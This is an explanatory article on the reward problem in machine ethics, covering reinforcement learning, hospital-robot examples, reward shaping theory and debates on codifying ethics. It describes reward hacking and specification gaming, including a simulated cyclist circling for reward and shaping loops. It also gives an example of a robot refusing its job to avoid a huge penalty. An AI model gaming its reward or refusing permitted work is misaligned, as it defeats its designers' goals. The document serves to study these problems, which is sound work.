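# The reward problem in machine ethics: stating ethical goals as a reward signal

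## What is reinforcement learning, and how could it teach a machine ethics?

Machine ethics studies how to make machines act in ethically acceptable ways. Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A designer supplies a rule that scores what the machine does, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Since about 2020, more and more researchers have combined the two by scoring good conduct high and bad conduct low, so that the algorithm learns how to act from the scores.

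The reward problem is the difficulty of finding a scoring rule that leads a machine to achieve the designer's ethical goal. The algorithm learns only from the scores, so it cannot correct for anything the designer meant but left out of them. Even a nearly right rule can lead to reward hacking, where a machine scores well but fails to achieve the goal.

Machine ethics took shape as a field in the mid-2000s. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued for it using the example of driverless trains, which were already running at airports and on some metro lines. A runaway train might have to go down one of two tracks with people on both, and the software of the day took no account of who they were. They also gave a more everyday example. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California without using a certain credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast. The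 card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and refused it. That refusal hurt nobody, but a medical system that refused someone an operation on similar grounds could harm the patient.

The three authors put off the question of whether a machine can really be a moral agent, with intentions and free will, and ask only for machines that act as if they were. Even that is hard for an engineer to specify. A good chess program wins games and a good robot vacuum cleaner cleans floors, but "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior". For example, it isn't clear whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if its owner's errands then have to wait.

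Value alignment, a field close to machine ethics, aims to make machines behave in line with human values. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) leave open whether the two fields disagree about anything fundamental, but they say that machine ethics has more often started from a particular moral theory than value alignment has.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

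Most surveys of machine ethics still use the division that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in *Artificial Morality* (2005).

In a top-down approach, the designer gives the machine explicit ethical rules or principles to follow. One example is Jeremy, a program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen described in 2005. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) class it as hedonistic act utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one that brings the most pleasure to the people it affects.

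In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns ethical behaviour from examples, feedback or experience, much as a small child learns how to behave before anyone explains a theory. In 2020 Nahian and colleagues trained models to tell proper from improper behaviour using *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well.

Hybrid approaches combine the two. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) gives the example of GenEth, a system for analysing ethical dilemmas. Experts in ethics supplied the input, and the system learned explicit rules from it for choosing between options in a medical case.

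One reason to prefer training a machine to giving it rules is that moral rules are hard to write. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports how a 2016 seminar of philosophers, computer scientists and others weighed the options. Rules have a large advantage, because engineers can in principle prove mathematically that a system's moral reasoning works as intended. But everyday moral principles are vague, depend on context and conflict with each other, and nobody has a complete formal version of them. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, but they don't determine what it should do when it must choose between sparing one person a grave harm and sparing several people a lesser one.

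Training seems to avoid this problem because it needs only a rich enough stock of cases with the right judgements attached, not a finished moral theory. The seminar's list of drawbacks was still long: training is slow and error-prone, people (including moral philosophers) disagree about what the right judgements are, and a machine that learned its morality from data may be unable to explain why its choices are moral. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), add that designers have no control over what such a machine learns. Allen and colleagues had also noted in 2006 that the developmental approach does not work very reliably on humans.

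Reinforcement learning only partly fits the "bottom-up" label that surveys usually give it. The machine learns its behaviour from experience, but a person has often decided beforehand what earns a reward and written that decision as a formula, which looks a good deal like giving the machine a principle. So it is far from obvious that the method avoids the need for explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept, such as harm, with an exact one that can serve the same purpose.

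### States, actions, rewards and return

Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. It describes an agent (whatever it is that selects the actions) moving through an environment step by step, and it has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions $A$ that the agent can take;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
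- a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which assigns a number to that step, negative if the step deserves a penalty;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A Markov reward also depends only on the present state and action.

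A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with later ones discounted. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the quantity to maximise is the expected return:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_{1} + \gamma r_{2} + \gamma^{2} r_{3} + \dots \,\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_{k+1} \,\right]$$

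Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first action after starting in state $s$, $r_2$ is the reward for the next, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that could happen while the agent follows policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps after the first is weighted about a third as heavily as the first. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state.

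For example, a hospital robot might be taking medicine to a ward when it meets a patient who has dropped a walking stick. If the robot drives past, it reaches the ward door (reward 0) and then delivers the medicine (reward 10). If it first picks up the stick, it earns a reward $h$, then the same two rewards one step later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving past has a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and helping has a return of $h + 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = h + 8.1$. The optimal policy is therefore to help if $h$ is more than 0.9 and to drive past if $h$ is less.

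The figure 0.9 comes from the delivery reward and the discount factor, not from anything about patients or courtesy. If the hospital raises the reward for a delivery to 100, the same small kindness has to earn more than 9 or the robot will stop doing it. A designer who writes an ethical reward is therefore deciding, intentionally or not, how much the ethical goal is worth relative to everything else the reward covers.

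### How trial and error leads to a policy

A person can work out the best policy in the example by hand, but a reinforcement learning agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards, and has to learn by acting. One of the simplest algorithms, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the algorithm updates the entry for the action just taken, using the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the new state.

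Suppose $h$ is 2 and every entry starts at zero. On its first run, the robot happens to drive past the patient and deliver the medicine, and the entry for delivering at the ward door becomes 10. On the second run, it drives past the patient again. That step earns no reward, but it leads to a state where the best entry is 10, so the entry for driving past becomes $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. In this way, the reward affects the entries for earlier steps, going back one step per run.

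At this point a robot that always chose the highest entry would always drive past, because the entry for picking up the stick is still zero. The algorithm therefore has to make it sometimes try something else, which is called exploration. Every method of this kind has to balance exploration against exploiting what the agent has already learned. The first time the robot picks up the stick, the entry for doing so rises only to 2, since the table has no values yet for what follows. Later in that run, the entry for driving on once the patient has the stick back becomes 9. The second time the robot picks up the stick, the entry for doing so becomes $2 + 0.9 \times 9 = 10.1$. That is higher than the 9 for driving past, so from then on the robot helps whenever it is not exploring, although nobody programmed an instruction to help.

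When actions have uncertain results, the algorithm moves each table entry only part of the way towards the new figure, so that the estimates average out over many runs. A table is impractical for problems with as many states as chess, so a neural network estimates the values instead, and many current methods train a second network to choose the actions. Two variants come up often in machine ethics. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several rewards separate, for instance one for the task and one for ethics, instead of using a single number. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

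### How many researchers put the ethics in the reward?

Knoks and Slavkovik describe the reasoning behind the recent work roughly as follows. Moral good and evil are further goals for a user to specify. A designer can express them in a separate reward function or add them to the one for the task, and standard algorithms then learn to maximize the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik call this reasoning sensible but very general, and note that researchers who follow it typically overlook moral philosophy.

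The best count of this work comes from a systematic review that Vishwanath and colleagues submitted in July 2024. They searched seven databases for papers that combined "reinforcement learning" with "machine ethics", "value alignment" or one of several related terms, and got 605 hits. They kept only journal articles, conference papers and book chapters published before 4 January 2024. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 62, the figure in their introduction, and a stricter check of relevance to both subjects left 48. The number of papers per year rose steadily from 2020 and was highest in 2023.

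They then recorded which part of the learning set-up each paper changed to get ethical behaviour. Twenty-two papers changed the reward function, eight the policy function, three the value function, two the neural network's objective function, and four something else, such as the set of available actions. Some papers are counted twice, so the 22 reward papers make up nearly two thirds of the 35 papers they could sort this way, and a little under half of all 48.

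In many of the papers, ethics was a second reward alongside one for profit or efficiency. In others it was a constraint, so good conduct earned nothing and bad conduct sometimes brought a penalty. A further group, most of them about sharing resources fairly, defined ethical behaviour as whatever most benefits a group of agents. Vishwanath and colleagues regard it as settled that such techniques can achieve a good deal, and they urge researchers to work instead on how objectives and constraints can represent ethics.

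A method can be popular among reinforcement learning researchers without being popular in machine ethics as a whole. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers across all methods. By 2024, reinforcement learning alone had a literature of about the same size, though Tolmeijer and colleagues included only papers with an implementation or enough detail to build one, while the later review also included purely theoretical work. The survey by Zhong and colleagues, from March 2025, is more recent but is not meant to be exhaustive. Its tables list 32 top-down works, most of them based on logic, and 12 bottom-up works, 6 of which use reinforcement learning.

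What ethics do the rewards contain? Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the papers by the ethical theory that influenced the algorithm most:

| Basis of the ethics | Entries | What makes an action right |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert values | 13 | People rate it highly or demonstrate it |
| Deontology | 12 | It complies with rules or duties |
| Consequentialism | 12 (one paper appears twice) | It has the best outcome |
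| Virtue ethics | 4 | A person of good character would do it |
| Unspecified | 5 | The paper names no theory |

The table's categories are less clear-cut than they look, because most of the papers do not state their ethical theory explicitly and the reviewers had to infer it. They counted a paper as deontological if the researchers had encoded rules or social norms, even when the agent then maximised a score. They counted it as consequentialist if it mentioned no such rules. Consequentialism is therefore partly a default category, and its 12 entries are weak evidence that anyone set out to build a consequentialist machine.

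Most of the papers also did not state who had decided what counts as right. Where the reviewers could tell, it was the developer, the user of the system, or an expert who demonstrated the behaviour. The reviewers ask authors to report the ethical assumptions in their implementations, because researchers who extend the work may otherwise pass those assumptions on without noticing.

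## Why does success depend on how well the reward states the designer's goal?

The hospital robot learned to pick up the walking stick because doing so led to a return of 10.1 instead of 9. The hospital may have wanted it to help out of respect for patients, or only to avoid complaints, but neither reason entered the robot's table. The argument for taking the reward seriously starts from there:

1. The learner has no access to the intended goal, which is whatever the designer wants it to do, written down or not. It receives only states and rewards.
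2. Training ranks policies by their return and by nothing else.
3. So if the goal and the reward disagree about which policy is best, training pushes towards the policy that the reward favours, and the disagreement can show up in behaviour.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts games with ordinary work. An Atari game has a score and a board game has a clear winner, but answering emails or running a business has neither. The objective of such work exists only in the user's intentions, and someone has to turn those intentions into numbers before reinforcement learning can start.

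*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal version. A reward function $r^*$ represents the designer's preferences, but these are too complex to write out exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ that only approximates $r^*$. If training works perfectly, it produces a policy

$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\hat{r}}(s_0),$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\hat{r}}(s_0)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the starting state, counted in proxy reward. The function $r^*$ does not appear in this expression. By the designer's own standard, the loss is $\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{r^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat{\pi}}_{r^*}(s_0)$. It is zero if the proxy leads to a policy that is also best under $r^*$, however different the two functions look. It can be large when they differ in a single entry.

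The word "can" in the third step matters. The disagreement may concern situations that never come up, or it may be too small to change which policy has the highest return. The learner may also be too weak to find the policy that the reward favours. Leike and colleagues note that skill cuts both ways here: a more capable agent is more likely to do something surprising that nobody intended, but it is also better at avoiding unsafe states. (An agent can also learn a different goal from a perfectly correct reward, but that is a separate problem.)

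A mismatch between the reward and the designer's goal can also stay hidden for a long time. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers who check that the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have thought of. The agent then meets a new kind of terrain, where maximising the same reward leads to behaviour they didn't intend.

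Their remedy challenges the second step, because it drops the assumption that an agent must take its reward at face value. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It infers which true objectives could have led a designer to write that reward for that training environment, and then plans cautiously in new environments. Their experiments suggest that this reduces the side effects of badly specified rewards. Interpreting the reward this way can make up for some of the designer's omissions, but the result still depends on what the designer wrote, because the agent's evidence consists of that reward and the environment it was written for.

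### Alice, Bob and two questions about the task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a thought experiment to separate two questions that people working with rewards easily confuse. Alice has a task that she would like Bob, a learning agent, to solve. The first question is what a task is, and the second is what signal Alice can use to convey it to Bob. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as an answer to the second question.

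The distinction between the task and the reward function is worth keeping in machine ethics. If they were the same, no reward could be mistaken, since whatever Bob did to maximise it would be the task by definition. A hospital that complains about its robot's manners is judging the robot against a task that exists apart from its rewards. The philosopher Marten Kaas's later case for reinforcement learning concerns whether Alice can leave that task vague in her own mind, so long as she rewards the right things.

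It isn't obvious even what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues consider a standard textbook environment, a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. People usually describe the task as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. This identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still at the start. Ethical goals often concern such differences, since a hospital cares a good deal about how its robot fails. So they also let the designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, or as a ranking of policies or of whole courses of events. A reward expresses the task if the returns it produces match what the designer specified. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

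The designer, Alice, may also know far more than the agent, Bob. The formal setting in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explicitly allows her to observe things that he cannot. For example, a night nurse can see that a patient is lying awake, while a robot without a microphone may have no way to detect it. The nurse's observation can still determine the reward, and the robot can then learn that using a certain corridor tends to lower its reward, without having any representation of sleep.

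### A robot that may wake a patient

Suppose a robot earns 20 for delivering medicine, loses 1 for each step, and loses $p$ if it wakes a patient. The short way takes 4 steps and wakes a patient with probability $q$. The long way takes 10 steps and never wakes anyone. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

$$\text{short way: } 20 - 4 - qp = 16 - qp \qquad\qquad \text{long way: } 20 - 10 = 10$$

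The short way earns more reward whenever $qp$ is below 6. If the robot is certain to wake someone, the penalty has to exceed 6 to make it take the long way. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 60.

With a one-in-ten chance of waking a patient, a penalty of 50 amounts to an expected penalty of only 5. A robot whose learning algorithm has worked perfectly therefore takes the short way every time and wakes a patient on about every tenth delivery. A designer could easily think the penalty is severe, because 50 is two and a half times the reward for the whole delivery.

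The reward of 20 for the delivery doesn't affect the robot's choice, because the robot earns it on both routes. To keep the robot off the short route, the expected penalty for waking patients must exceed the deduction for the six steps that route saves. If a manager doubles the deduction per step to 2 to speed up deliveries, this threshold rises from 6 to 12, and the robot will take the short route despite a penalty of 10, even when it is certain to wake patients.

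The designer's beliefs matter as well. Someone who thinks that the short way always wakes a patient might sensibly choose $p = 10$. If the true chance is one in ten, the robot will take the short way, even though the reward was right for the ward its designer imagined. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) bases its definition of the problem on such cases, and counts a reward as misspecified when the policy the agent finds for it does not satisfy the user's expectations. Users choose a reward by predicting what an agent will do with it, so a false belief about the agent can lead them to choose badly. In one of the paper's cases, a person is confused about some buttons, and no reward function would both lead the agent to the outcome this person wants and look correct to them. On this view, it is a mistake to search for a person's "true" reward function and pass it on to the agent.

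Like the reward for picking up the stick, every penalty sets an exchange rate, here between a wrong and a convenience. At $p = 60$, waking one patient counts as much as sixty steps of the robot's time, even if the designer would deny that sleep and steps are comparable. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Littman and others on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". A sick person's sleep is even harder to value. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward counts for nothing, so if there is no penalty for blocking a nurse's way, the robot will do it to save a single step.

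Making the penalty enormous does not solve the problem. Allen and colleagues distinguished hard constraints, which a machine must never violate, from soft ones, which may stretch in pursuit of other goals. A finite penalty is always a soft constraint, though a large one can look hard for a while. Suppose $p$ is a million and even the long way carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of waking someone. The expected penalty on the long way is 1,000, while the reward for the delivery is only 20. If the robot can refuse the job without penalty, it will, and the patient will go without the medicine.

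### How discounting shrinks a distant harm

The example so far has ignored the discount factor, which gives later harms less weight against immediate rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 100 that is 30 steps away is multiplied by $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.04, so it counts about as much as an immediate penalty of 4.

Suppose the short way always disturbs a patient, but the harm appears only later, when the tired patient falls, and the hospital applies the penalty then, 30 steps after the robot's first step. Discounting reduces this penalty to 4% of its size. It also makes the short way more attractive, because the reward for the delivery arrives sooner. Before any penalty, the short way has a return of about 11.1 and the long way about 1.2. The penalty must therefore exceed about 234 to make up the gap of 9.9, whereas a penalty of 6 was enough without discounting.

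With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same harm would keep about 74% of its weight. An engineer may choose between 0.9 and 0.99 because one of them makes learning faster or more stable, without considering patients. In the thought experiment about Alice and Bob, Abel and colleagues allow Alice to choose the discount factor along with the reward. In an ethical application she has good reason to do so, because the discount factor is part of what she conveys to Bob.

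### Which differences are harmless?

Two rewards can differ without changing which policy is best. If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, all the returns scale in proportion and the best policy stays the same. The medicine robot behaves the same with 200 for a delivery, 10 for a step and $10p$ for waking a patient.

Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change which behavior is best in a task that never ends, but it can in a task that does, such as the medicine run, which ends on delivery. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, each step's reward changes from −1 to 1, and a robot that doesn't discount future rewards can collect more by wandering the corridors forever than by delivering the medicine.

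Within a single known environment, a designer can change the reward in many more ways without changing the optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the full set of these changes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Roughly, the rewards can take any values that keep the best action in each state the best. That is why any reward above 0.9 for picking up the stick led to the same behaviour, and why a designer who can't say exactly how bad it is to wake a patient may still get a robot that behaves as intended.

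This tolerance may not hold in another ward. Where waking is certain, penalties of 10 and 1,000 both send the robot the long way, so its behaviour doesn't show which one the designer chose. Where the chance of waking is one in ten, the expected penalties are 1 and 100, and a robot trained there takes the short way with the smaller penalty but the long way with the larger. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. Two such rewards can give every action the same expected reward in one environment, yet in another their expected rewards can differ by any amount for actions whose transition probabilities have changed. Good behaviour in one hospital is therefore limited evidence that the reward states the designer's goal.

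### Rewards that only speed up learning

Designers also add rewards to help the agent find a solution, which Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs" and distinguish from reward that defines the task. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent exploring at random may hardly ever reach it. Adding rewards along the way, called reward shaping, can help.

Shaping can change the task by accident. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but hadn't punished it for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) gives a simple numerical example in lecture slides on reward shaping. Four positions lead to a goal with a reward of 100, and every move between them has a reward of −1. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal makes the reward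 2 for a move forward and leaves it at −1 for a move back. Each trip forward and back therefore adds 1 to the total, and without discounting an agent can repeat it until the total exceeds the reward for reaching the goal.

The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

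$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position. A move forward still gains a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3, and every move carries a penalty of 1. A trip forward and back totals $2 - 4 = -2$, the same as without shaping.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) has a short proof that this always works. Over a course of events that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

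$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is less than 1, the first term on the right goes to zero as $T$ grows. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) further concludes that this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, because every policy's value shifts by the same amount. This is useful in practice because real algorithms often stop short of the optimum.

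Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that positive scaling and potential-based shaping are the only changes to the reward that never make a worse policy optimal, whatever the environment. Other changes may be safe if the designer knows more about the environment.

Wiewiora (2011) shows that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potentials in its table of estimates. For the hospital robot, shaping would be equivalent to starting with higher estimates for some states than for others. The robot might try picking up the stick sooner, but shaping wouldn't change whether doing so was best.

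The theorem implies that adding a potential-based ethical term to a task's reward cannot change which policies are optimal. If an agent would have harmed people under the original reward, it would still do so with the added term once fully trained. An ethical term is useful only if it changes which policies are optimal, so it can't have the guarantee that makes shaping safe. The designer therefore has to set its size as carefully as the penalty for waking a patient.

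*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states that the guarantee also requires a task that goes on forever or has a final state the agent cannot leave. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the term $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the agent can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical result assumes a fixed potential, whereas in current systems the guidance often changes as the agent learns. Later work extended the classical proof to some potentials that vary with time, but it is still unknown how fast the guidance can change without making learning unstable.

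According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee. Those robots work, so engineers can succeed without it when they can watch a machine run and adjust its bonuses. But each such bonus is part of the task, even if the engineer thinks of it as a hint, and engineers will find it harder to spot a mistaken trade-off between a patient's sleep and a few saved steps than a robot that falls over.

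### What early machine ethics said about goals

Reinforcement learning had little place in machine ethics at first. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard complained that every symposium paper on implementation used logic, except one by Marcello Guarini that trained a neural network on examples. Hibbard had a grievance because the symposium had rejected his own paper.

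*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes the bottom-up approach partly in terms of reward. Designers create an environment in which an agent explores courses of action and earns rewards for morally praiseworthy behaviour. Wallach writes that a top-down theory defines what is moral, whereas the goal of a bottom-up approach, if it has one, is more like "an ideal to be discovered". He also considers it unclear what goal would suit an evolving moral agent, or how to define it usefully.

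When an agent, Bob, learns from rewards given by Alice, she has to recognise praiseworthy behaviour in order to reward it. She therefore needs the moral ideal, or at least reliable judgement about particular cases, before Bob can learn anything from her. Bob's exploration can discover a policy, but it won't correct Alice's ideas about morality if they are wrong.

The same difficulty affects attempts to evolve moral agents in a simulation, where a measure of fitness takes the place of the return used in reinforcement learning. Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral". Game theorists had suggested that natural selection might favour cooperation and fairness. If so, a designer could select for survival and get some morality as a by-product. Wallach saw a risk in this too, because greed may be essential to evolution. Computers may have a moral advantage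 over people because they lack such base motives, and evolved agents might lose that advantage.

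## Does learning from reward avoid having to define ethical terms?

A nurse who rewards the hospital robot has to recognise a considerate act, but nurses can do that without being able to define consideration. Most people can recognise what most ethical words describe without being able to define them. If recognition is enough, a designer who trains a machine by reward doesn't have to define terms such as "harm" exactly enough for a machine to apply them, as the designer of a rule-following machine must. The difficulty of defining them that exactly is the explication problem, and the hope of avoiding it is a large part of why people in machine ethics are drawn to reinforcement learning.

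### Carnap's criteria and Strawson's objection

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out how explication replaces an inexact concept, taken from everyday life or an early stage of science, with a more exact one. One of his examples is "fish". In an older everyday sense, a fish was any animal that lived in water, so whales were fish. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that has gills throughout its life. The new concept supports many more generalisations than the sailors' one did, but zoologists did not arrive at it by discovering what sailors meant by the word.

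Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria:

- similarity: the new concept should apply in most of the cases where people have used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences;
- exactness: explicit rules should fix how to use it and connect it with other scientific concepts;
- fruitfulness: it should help people to state many general laws or theorems;
- simplicity: it should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

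Carnap thought an explication could be judged as more or less satisfactory, but not as true or false, because the concept it replaces is vague.

P. F. Strawson objected, in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap, that this procedure changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and replacing it with an exact one doesn't solve the puzzle. Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they don't understand the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocket knife, useful for many purposes, but that some purposes need a specialised tool.

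Part of Strawson's objection doesn't apply to machine design, because a hospital wants good behavior from its robot rather than philosophical insight. The rest becomes more serious. When a hospital tells patients its robot will do no harm, it is using "harm" in the everyday sense, and patients will rely on that. If the robot's exact concept covers only bruises and fractures, the hospital hasn't delivered what it promised. So similarity, on which Carnap was fairly lenient, probably matters most here. Fruitfulness has to mean something like leading to acceptable decisions, since nobody needs the robot to discover laws about harm.

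Bertrand Russell, more pessimistic than Carnap, wrote that everything is "vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise, and that the precise version is then remote from what you meant. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes this remark when discussing how to state human desires exactly enough for machines. It mentions one possible way forward, which is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people want. This "seemingly" makes it unnecessary to spell those desires out, but whether it does depends on what people must provide for the machines to learn.

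### Does an insult count as harm?

Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, calls rules like "do no harm" useless until someone defines harm, and asks whether harm includes insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property.

If the hospital defines harm as physical injury, the definition is fairly exact and very simple, but it permits the robot to insult a patient or to tell a frightened one that nobody is coming. The hospital could instead say that an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A wounding insult would then count as harm, and so would a lie with bad effects, but a comforting lie that nobody discovers would not. This definition is also too broad. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley (2012), Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been, yet hardly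 anyone would say that Batman had harmed him. Bradley concluded that philosophers would do better without the concept of harm, but a hospital can't easily do without it.

Any action could injure someone, so, as Leben notes, a robot with no threshold for likely harm could not do anything. Suppose the hospital permits every action with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day, each with a risk just under the limit, will injure about 18 people a year. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as one action. If a delivery consists of ten movements, each with a risk of 0.09%, the rule permits every movement, but the risk of the whole delivery is about 0.9%, nine times the limit.

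Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, applied the principle to healthcare robots and found that a designer needs more than a list of harms. The designer must also decide which harms are the robot's concern, which they call its sphere of responsibility. An eldercare robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing injuries on the second floor, but if it can perceive an injury there, it may be responsible for calling an ambulance. Some omissions also count as causing harm. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge in an incision causes the infection that follows, rather than merely allowing it.

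The list is hard to write because danger depends on who is there. A household vacuum robot that bumps into a toe does negligible harm, but a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly person's cane may cause a serious injury. One member of the team is therefore building a "harm ontology", a network of facts that links the features of objects to the vulnerabilities of particular people. It will cover injuries, emotional, financial and reputational harm, and harm to dignity.

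Even a complete list of harms wouldn't settle what to do. A robot surgeon, for example, must treat an accidentally nicked artery as harm but not a proper incision, though both damage the body. Hutler and colleagues also regard some trade-offs, such as privacy against the usefulness of facial recognition, as political questions for democratic institutions to decide.

### Can anyone write ethics down as a code?

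All this could simply be a lot of work. Some philosophers think nobody could finish it, because no set of principles captures what a good person knows.

John McDowell argued for this in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He described virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, and he doubted that any adult moral outlook fits into a formula. Whatever rules a thoughtful person drew up, following them mechanically would sooner or later seem wrong to that person in some case. McDowell used Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6 correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and thinks this is going on in the same way. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, people's agreement about how to go on rests on shared human responses, which a formula can't replace.

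Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. In his example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if the friend had stolen it from a library. If all moral reasons behave like this, a principle that gives a feature the same weight in every case will be wrong in some cases. Dancy's view, particularism, is that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all.

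Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that context-dependent reasons are compatible with principles. A principle can include the exception, such as "return what you borrow to the lender, unless the lender stole it." A particularist will ask whether the list of exceptions ever ends, and I know of no way for a designer to be sure that it does.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn a word such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. This would be a mystery, they argued, if cruel acts had no describable pattern in common. Their argument suggests that a learner could acquire the pattern even if nobody could state it.

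McDowell claimed that ethics cannot be codified in principles that people could state and then apply without already having moral sensitivity. A trained neural network is a finite program, but it would not refute this claim if it matched good human judgement, because its billions of numerical weights are not principles of that kind. McDowell's argument also gives a designer no assurance about how the network would handle new cases, because a machine lacks the shared human responses that, in his view, lead people to agree about them.

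A practical reply gives up on completeness. In 2004 Julia Annas criticised theories that treat ethics like a computer manual to be followed. A manual may still be good enough where the right answers are fairly uncontroversial, if people decide the hard cases themselves. A short one may well be enough in a hospital corridor, for example. In such places, rules also let people predict what the machine will do and trace why it did it. Tyler Cook takes roughly this line. According to Ohio State University's *Congratulations to Tyler Cook on his Ph.D* (2023), he gives a qualified defence of top-down design in his dissertation and warns against building AI that can theorise about ethics.

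### Kaas's case for raising ethical machines

In the 2021 book chapter *Raising Ethical Machines*, Marten Kaas argues that all top-down approaches are fundamentally limited and that bottom-up approaches, in particular reinforcement learning, do not have the same problems. Kaas also argues that reinforcement learning is the best way to implement machine ethics in *Implementing machine ethics*, a 2022 doctoral thesis at University College Cork.

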